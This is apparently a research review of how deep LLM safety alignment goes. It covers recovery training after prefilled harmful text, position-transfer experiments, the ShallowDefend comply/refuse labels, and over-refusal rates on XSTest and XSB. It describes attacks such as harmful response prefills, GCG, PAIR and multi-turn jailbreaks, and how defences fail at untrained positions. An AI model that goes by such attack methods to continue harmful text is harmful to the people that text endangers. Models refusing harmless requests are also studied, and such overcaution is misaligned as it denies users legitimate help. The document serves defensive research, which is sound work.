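| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0 | 72.7 |
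| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8 | 71.8 |

Bach and colleagues compare their method with recovery examples only on Llama-2, which was the easiest case. Recovery examples reduced the rate to 0.8%, almost as low as the 0.5% with their method. Against GCG, the rates were 1.6% with recovery examples and 0.4% with their method, a difference well within the spread of the results. The comparison gives no reason to prefer their method, which is more complicated.

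After the training, Qwen3-8B also deliberated about safety more often and with better results. It deliberated in 231 of its 384 responses, and 196 of those were safe.

### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young's remedy is a penalty that still acts on the model beyond the harm horizon. It needs a set $R$ of recovery tokens, such as "I" and "Sorry", and a supply of harmful prefixes. At each position $t$ the model pays

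$$\mu\,\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\big(1 - P_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes it fade along the response. The usual KL penalty pulls the other way, towards the base model.

Past the horizon, the best compromise has a simple form. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of writing a recovery token next, and let $\beta = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$. The optimal probability $p^*$ satisfies

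$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta$$

The penalty adds $\beta$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$. If $p_0$ is 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999. Setting $\beta$ = 5 makes them about 148 times larger, which raises the probability to 13%.

Fading quickly weakens this effect. With $\mu$ = 5 and $\gamma$ = 0.98, $\beta$ falls to 5 × 0.98⁹⁹, or about 0.68, by token 100. That only doubles the odds of a recovery token, so the probability is 0.2%. At 13% per token, a model would write a recovery token after about eight tokens on average, and at 0.2% after about 500. Reaching 13% at token 100 would take a $\mu$ of about 37. Without fading, a $\mu$ of 5 is enough everywhere, but the model then moves away from its base model at every position, which may reduce its fluency or knowledge.

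The formula also describes only the end point of training. If a single recovery token has current probability $p$, the gradient of Young's penalty with respect to that token's logit has size $\beta p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.1%, this is about 0.001$\beta$, so the model learns very slowly when recovery is unlikely, which is when the penalty is most needed. The second term in DeRTa's loss is nearly identical, with "sorry" as the only recovery token and no fading, but it penalizes $-\log p$. Its gradient has size $1-p$, which is 0.999 at the same probability. Developers who want to use Young's penalty would probably do better to use the logarithm of the recovery probability.

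### Is one token a recovery?

Young's penalty rewards the model for a single word but doesn't train what comes after it, so the word may not lead to a refusal. "I" can start a refusal, but it can also continue the harmful instructions ("I would begin with the lock on the back door"). Even "Sorry" could introduce a correction to step 3. The optimal solution raises the probability of every token in $R$ by the same factor, so it encourages these continuations as well as refusals.

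DeRTa provides some evidence that training a model to say one well-chosen word after harmful text is usually enough for it to recover. When training included the "sorry" term but put no harmful prefixes before the example refusals, "sorry" was the only word the model was trained to say after harmful text. The average harmful-response rate across the six attacks fell from 70.6% to 14.6%. The model was also trained on ordinary refusals, so it presumably knew how to continue after "sorry" and only needed to learn when to say it. Adding full refusals after harmful prefixes reduced the rate further, to 8.8%.

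"Sorry" is a better recovery token than "I" because it rarely appears in the middle of an answer for other reasons. Testers should still read what follows it, because a model can apologize and then continue the harmful answer, and a count of recovery tokens would score that as a full recovery.

### False alarms

A model that can break off a harmful answer at any token may also break off a harmless one, and this risk grows with the length of the answer. If the chance of wrongly stopping is 0.1% at each token, about 39% of harmless 500-token answers would be cut off. Keeping that share below 5% requires a chance of about one in 10,000 per token. Training that makes refusal more likely at every position must therefore also teach the model to distinguish harmful from harmless text very accurately.

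DeRTa at first made Llama-3-70B refuse more harmless requests. The model wrongly refused 18.8% of the XSTest requests after ordinary safety training and 64.0% after DeRTa. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 examples from XSTest to the training data, the rate fell to 18.0%, but the average harmful-response rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The drop in wrong refusals is encouraging, but the added examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so the model may wrongly refuse other kinds of harmless requests more often.

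The model trained to reset also does so unnecessarily. The ordinary Llama-3-8B model gave harmful answers to about 5% of the harmful requests, while the model trained to reset did so on about 50% of them, so many of the resets must have followed text that was fine. One reason may be that in the second kind of pair Zhang, Chi and colleagues built, the rejected response contains both an unnecessary reset and a harmful answer. The model can learn from that pair to avoid the harmful answer without learning much about when a reset is unnecessary. They mention a pair that would fix this, with a safe answer after the unnecessary reset, but didn't try it.

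An unnecessary reset is a much smaller problem than an unnecessary refusal because the user still gets an answer. On the harmful requests, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut useful output per second by about 12%. Slightly lowering the reset token's logit removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

Another approach trains models to recover from both unsafe and overly cautious beginnings. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) follows an earlier method, RECAP, in starting half of the training examples with flawed reasoning. The reasoning starts out unsafe for harmful requests and too cautious for harmless ones, where the model has to overcome the caution and help. The model therefore can't succeed by always refusing after a flawed beginning. The paper uses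 the same procedure to produce flawed beginnings for training and testing, so good results would show recovery from that kind of beginning but not necessarily from others.

### When stopping is the wrong response

Young notes that refusing partway through may sometimes be worse than finishing the response and adding context. For example, an answer about a medicine is more dangerous if it stops after the dose but before the warning than if it is complete. Even when stopping is right, it can't undo harm from text the user has already read. Resets and deletions avoid this only if the software delays showing the text.

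How the model should recover also depends on what went wrong. If the request is harmful, the model should abandon the answer. If someone asks for a long program and the model adds an offensive comment, it should remove the comment and finish the program. The recovery examples and DeRTa's "sorry" term cover only harmful requests, so they teach the model to refuse, not to repair an otherwise good answer. Sel and colleagues' training data include repairs, and their reward requires the continuation to be useful as well as safe, so their method is the best suited to a response that starts well and goes wrong later without any attack.

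### Tests by developers

These experiments mostly use models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and none has more than 70 billion. For the largest models, much of the evidence has to come from the developers, particularly where outsiders can no longer supply the start of a response.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to pre-written openings, also describes a trade-off like DeRTa's. In tests on cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

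Good results on other safety tests don't show how well a model recovers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in 2026, had the best score so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. To pass, the model has to ignore those instructions from the start. A model could do that every time and still continue a harmful task once it had begun.

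## Does position-aware training deepen alignment or move its weak point?

Position-aware training partly deepens alignment and partly moves its weak point later in the response. A model trained to recover from harmful beginnings is also much safer when harmful text appears later in its response, even though it wasn't trained on such cases. But it fails more often there than at the start.

### What each possibility predicts

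Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. If the model learned to react to harmful text wherever it appears, its alignment is deeper, and it should also recover from harmful text at token 200. But if it learned only what to do near the start, it should continue harmful text at token 200 as often as it did before, and the training has just moved the weak point later in the response.

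These predictions differ only at positions left out of training, so many results on recovery can't separate them. For instance, Qi and colleagues trained on harmful prefixes of up to 100 tokens and tested with prefixes of 5 to 40, all within the trained range.

All positions share the same parameters, so training at token 50 will usually have some effect at token 200, but the effect could be too small to matter.

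### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests, with equal weight on ordinary instructions. They trained one copy to refuse straight after the prompt, another to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and the third to refuse after a partial refusal followed by 50 tokens of harmful text.

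They chose the cut-off point to make this training hard. For each example they drew 32 candidate points and gave each a score:

$$\Phi = \overline{\log P}(\text{harmful continuation}) - \overline{\log P}(\text{likeliest refusal})$$

The bars denote an average over tokens, and the refusal is the most likely of four short refusals. If the typical probability per token is 0.5 for the harmful continuation and 0.1 for the refusal, the score at that point is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1, or about 1.6. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, the score is about 0.3. The model is trained on the point with the highest score, where the harmful continuation is most likely relative to the refusal.

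They then tested all three copies on HEx-PHI with harmful text of different lengths, either at the start of the response or inserted partway through a refusal. These are the harmful-response rates, averaged over three runs:

| Trained on | Harmful text in the test | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | at the start | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
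| Plain refusals | later | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Harmful beginnings | at the start | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Harmful beginnings | later | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Later insertions | at the start | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Later insertions | later | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

If training on harmful beginnings had only moved the weak point, the model would have failed on later insertions about as often as the model trained on plain refusals, between 77% and 86% of the time. If it had fully deepened alignment, the rates would have matched those of the model trained on later insertions. The real rates lie in between, and a simple ratio shows where:

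$$\text{transfer} = \frac{r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{beginnings}}}{r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{insertions}}}$$

Here each $r$ is a model's harmful-response rate after later insertions. The ratio is 0 if nothing carries over and 1 if everything does. With 25 harmful tokens, it is (76.6 − 18.4) / (76.6 − 2.7), or 79%. It falls to 75%, 71% and 64% as the harmful text gets longer. Lyu and colleagues write that training on harmful beginnings "transfers poorly" to later insertions, which understates how much carries over.

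They have a point about what remains, though. The model trained on harmful beginnings still fails on later insertions about six times as often as the model trained on them. That matters if an attacker can try again. If five attempts were independent, an 18.4% failure rate per attempt would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with 13% at a failure rate of 2.7%. (Real attempts on the same request aren't independent, so the true gap is probably smaller.)

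In the other direction, the model trained on later insertions did nearly as well after harmful beginnings as the model trained on those beginnings, with a transfer of 96% or more at every length. But this isn't a clean test of transfer to an untrained position. In a refusal of 325 tokens, at least one of 32 random points falls within the first five tokens about 39% of the time. If the model was most inclined to continue harmful text there, the scoring rule would have picked that point, and the training would have covered the start as well.

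The tests also change more than the position of the harmful text. When that text appears later, it follows a refusal, a sequence absent from the examples with harmful beginnings. The model may have failed more often because this sequence was unfamiliar rather than because the text came late. The model trained on later insertions could also benefit from having an earlier refusal to return to.

Both kinds of recovery training also fixed the length of the harmful beginning at 50 tokens. Both models failed about twice as often when the harmful beginning was 100 tokens long as when it was 50. Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the length in training, but kept it fixed for simplicity.

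### The weak point in other models

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models but did not include a copy trained on plain refusals. The rates below are for 100 harmful tokens, the hardest length in every case.

| Model | Trained on | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | harmful beginnings | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | later insertions | 21.2% | 5.9% |
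| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | harmful beginnings | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | later insertions | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | harmful beginnings | 22.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | later insertions | 29.2% | 6.6% |

Position-aware training moves the weak point in all three models. After training on harmful beginnings, they are more vulnerable later in the response, and after training on later insertions, they are more vulnerable at the start. An attacker who could choose either position would succeed less often against the Llama models if those models were trained on later insertions instead of harmful beginnings. For Gemma, the same change would raise the attacker's success rate slightly, from 24.8% to 29.2%.

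After harmful beginnings, the copy of Gemma trained on later insertions did worse at all four lengths, by 4.6 to 6.7 points, so the result isn't just chance at one length. Training on both kinds of example would be the obvious remedy, but the comparison doesn't include it.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the Llama-2 copy trained on later insertions against attacks that change only the prompt. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 requests from HarmBench, and PAIR's fell from 7.5% to 1.0%. The comparison is with the original model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra refusals in the training data rather than from the position of the harmful text.

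Park and Kim report the same kind of transfer. They trained models on text with simulated disturbances in the middle of a response, which made the models more robust both to text inserted midway and to attacks on the first few tokens. How strongly this supports the view that position-aware training deepens alignment depends on how close the simulated disturbances were to the start of the response.

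### A decision the model has to write down

The method in *ShallowDefend* deliberately places the decision to comply or refuse before the reply. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a label, COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then its reply. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, so that the last message looks innocent and the model naturally begins its reply helpfully.

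The training uses reinforcement learning on conversations known to be harmful or harmless. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final label is right and it writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, a model could write REFUSE on harmful conversations and stop there. Another version uses a separate language model to judge the reply, and adds a label for steering the user towards something safe.

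The table shows average harmful-response rates on five sets of such conversations, and the share of safe XSTest requests that each model refused.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, safe requests refused | Qwen3-8B, harmful | Qwen3-8B, safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1% | 10.0% | 53.9% | 7.2% |
| Instructed to use the format | 33.7% | 8.0% | 28.2% | 14.8% |
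| Trained, reward for the label | 9.6% | 20.4% | 6.6% | 26.4% |
| Trained, reward from a judge | 7.1% | 21.6% | 12.4% | 16.8% |

(The second row uses the instructions with two labels.) The trained models did worse than their averages on attacks written by people, still giving harmful responses in 25% to 42% of conversations.

To test whether the label controls the reply, the researchers forced a label in 104 conversations and let the model write the rest. After a forced REFUSE, even the untrained models always replied safely. After a forced COMPLY, the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, but the trained ones were far safer. The training had therefore changed more than the choice of label.

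In another version, they trained the model only on the tokens up to and including the label, not on the reply. This made the model more robust than training on the whole output did, but it also refused somewhat more harmless requests. Removing the label but keeping the assessment did the most damage of any change they tried. That model did worse than the original against the attacks written by people.

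These experiments are better evidence than the KL profile. The researchers measured KL on the original model's answers, which contain neither an assessment nor a label. The KL peak therefore falls on ordinary answer text, near where the trained model would have written its label, and doesn't show what happens when the trained model reaches its decision.

In the test closest to the question of depth, the researchers forced REFUSE and then supplied the first few tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model held up well against short harmful beginnings but weakened gradually as they got longer. The trained Qwen3 model was only slightly more robust than its untrained version.

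So the method mainly moves where alignment is decided, and deepens it somewhat in one of two models. *ShallowDefend* acknowledges that the defence wouldn't survive an attacker who can write as much of the model's output as they like, and assumes one who controls only the user's messages. The attacks were also fixed scripts that didn't react to the model's replies, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against someone who adapts to it.

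### Refusal spread across a model's components

Alignment can also be concentrated in a few parts of the model itself. To study how training affects this, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and compared ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model.

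The goal was a model whose refusals don't depend on a few components, that can be steered towards safety without damaging its other abilities, and whose safety behaviour developers can correct by editing a small part of it. None of the nine trained models had all three properties.

Redundancy makes refusal hard to break by damaging one component, but it also makes refusal hard to adjust by editing one. In Gemma after SFT, many components had similar effects on refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a single attention head, the harmful-response rate barely changed, probably because the other components made up for it.

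Editing more of the model sometimes worked better. After ORPO, Gemma refused 31.2% of safe XSTest requests, and steering several whole layers away from refusal lowered this to 20.4%, with only a small rise in harmful responses. But in Llama after SFT, the same kind of edit toward refusal reduced accuracy on 200 MMLU questions from 35.5% to 16.5% with moderate steering and to zero with stronger steering.

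Those accuracy figures warrant some caution. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The Llama model trained with ORPO scored only 28.5% before any steering, so it had little measurable ability to lose on this test. A score of zero must mean that the model stopped giving usable answers, because even random answers would score higher.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter when a model reads a request. They didn't start the model's responses with harmful text, so their study doesn't test depth along a response. A model could spread refusal over hundreds of components that all act on the first token, or rely on one component that acts at every token. The study's results suggest that improving one kind of robustness may weaken another, but they don't rule out a method that combines all three properties.

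### The cost in refused requests

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often each model gave harmful responses to jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and how often it refused safe XSTest requests:

| Training | Llama, harmful | Llama, safe refused | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, safe refused | Qwen3, harmful | Qwen3, safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
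| SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

In all three models, ordinary SFT led to more harmful responses and more refusals of safe requests than ORPO did, so safety and excess refusals don't simply trade off here. The training data may explain part of this, because ORPO needs pairs of responses and so used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Even so, the table shows that a model can refuse many harmless requests and still be unsafe.

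The safety gains in *ShallowDefend* came with a more direct downside, as the models also refused more harmless requests. Refusals of safe XSTest requests roughly doubled for Llama and rose two- to fourfold for Qwen3. On XSB, another set of harmless requests that look dangerous, refusals rose from 30.0% to at least 50.0% for Llama and from 15.6% to at least 42.6% for Qwen3.

Such requests are rare in ordinary use. If 1% of harmless requests looked this alarming, a rise of ten percentage points in their refusal rate would mean one extra refusal per 1,000 harmless requests. For someone who works in computer security or medicine, the share of alarming-looking requests could be far higher.

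General ability seemed unaffected in *ShallowDefend*, where average scores on six benchmarks stayed within one point of the original models' scores. But these benchmarks don't use the chat format, so the models never wrote an assessment or a label. In real conversations, rated for quality on a ten-point scale, Llama's score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the reward for labels and to 5.21 with the judge's reward, while Qwen3's rose from about 6.1 to 7.4 and 7.0, respectively.

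Lyu and colleagues' main experiments cover only harmful requests, so we don't yet know whether their large gains after later insertions come with more refusals of harmless requests. This is the most important gap in their comparison.

### Keeping users out of the reply

A company can also leave the model unchanged and stop users from writing the start of its reply. Anthropic does this for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which return an error if a request includes the beginning of the reply. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says the same rule applied to those two models and to Claude Fable 5. Agno treats the restriction as also covering Claude models accessed through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

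Developers lose a useful tool this way. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended starting the reply with an opening brace so that the model would skip its introduction and begin with structured data. It also suggested prefilling to keep the model in character during role-play. Anthropic now tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead, but the model can fail to follow them, so they don't guarantee how a reply starts as a prefilled brace did.

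The restriction doesn't make the alignment any deeper. A model can still slip partway through a long answer without any help from the user.

Harmful text can also come from earlier in the conversation, and Anthropic has begun to limit changes there too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the software returns an error if someone has altered the messages before a block of the model's reasoning. The stated purpose is to stop competitors from extracting that reasoning to train their own models. Developers can still send an edited conversation if they let the software drop the affected reasoning, so the check isn't a general barrier against harmful text in the history.

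Restrictions of this kind suit a method like *ShallowDefend*, which relies on attackers having no access to the model's output. They are a poor substitute for recovery training when a model works as an agent, because its own earlier mistakes can become the harmful beginning.

### What a fair test of depth would need

A fair test would vary the position of harmful text separately from the kind of text before it. For example, testers could place the same 50 harmful tokens after 50, 200 or 1,000 tokens of a refusal, a harmless partial answer or other harmful text. If failures rise with distance for all three kinds of preceding text, position itself matters. If they rise only when the preceding text is harmful, the cause is the amount of harmful text. Lyu and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations.

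Developers should keep some positions, lengths and kinds of disturbance out of the training data and use them for testing. For example, a developer might train on disturbances in the first 100 tokens and test on disturbances between tokens 300 and 500. Measuring how much protection transfers also requires two comparison models, one trained on plain refusals and one trained on the held-out positions. Without them, a harmful-response rate of 20% could mean that most of the protection carried over or that the test was easy.

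AISI found that models can sometimes detect text they didn't write, so some of the harmful text should come from the model being tested. Testers could sample many responses to each request and keep the rare ones that start to go wrong. This is slow for a model whose responses seldom go wrong, but those responses are the ones that matter when nobody is attacking the model.

Testers should also insert passages from one harmless answer into another and check that the model continues or repairs the text. A model that apologizes and refuses has learned to react to sudden changes rather than to harm, yet it would still score well on a test with only harmful insertions. Testers should also have the model write long answers to harmless requests without insertions and count how often it breaks off.

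Scoring the results requires a judge, and preferably several, to read the whole continuation instead of counting apologies. In *ShallowDefend*, six automated judges agreed only moderately on which of 3,738 conversations had ended in harm. The tests also need repeating. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice with the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless requests changed from refused to answered.

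Finally, the test should include an attacker who knows how the defence works and looks for where it fails. The attacker would search over positions and kinds of text if the model was trained on insertions, or try to mislead the assessment if the defence is *ShallowDefend*. The test should report the harmful-response rate at the worst position, since an average over positions can hide a single weak spot.

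The worst of many measurements will look bad partly by chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% at each of 20 positions, and testers try 330 requests at each. The highest of the 20 measured rates will be around 7% on average, even though no position is weaker than the others. Testers can avoid this error by using half of the requests to find the worst position and the other half to measure the failure rate there.
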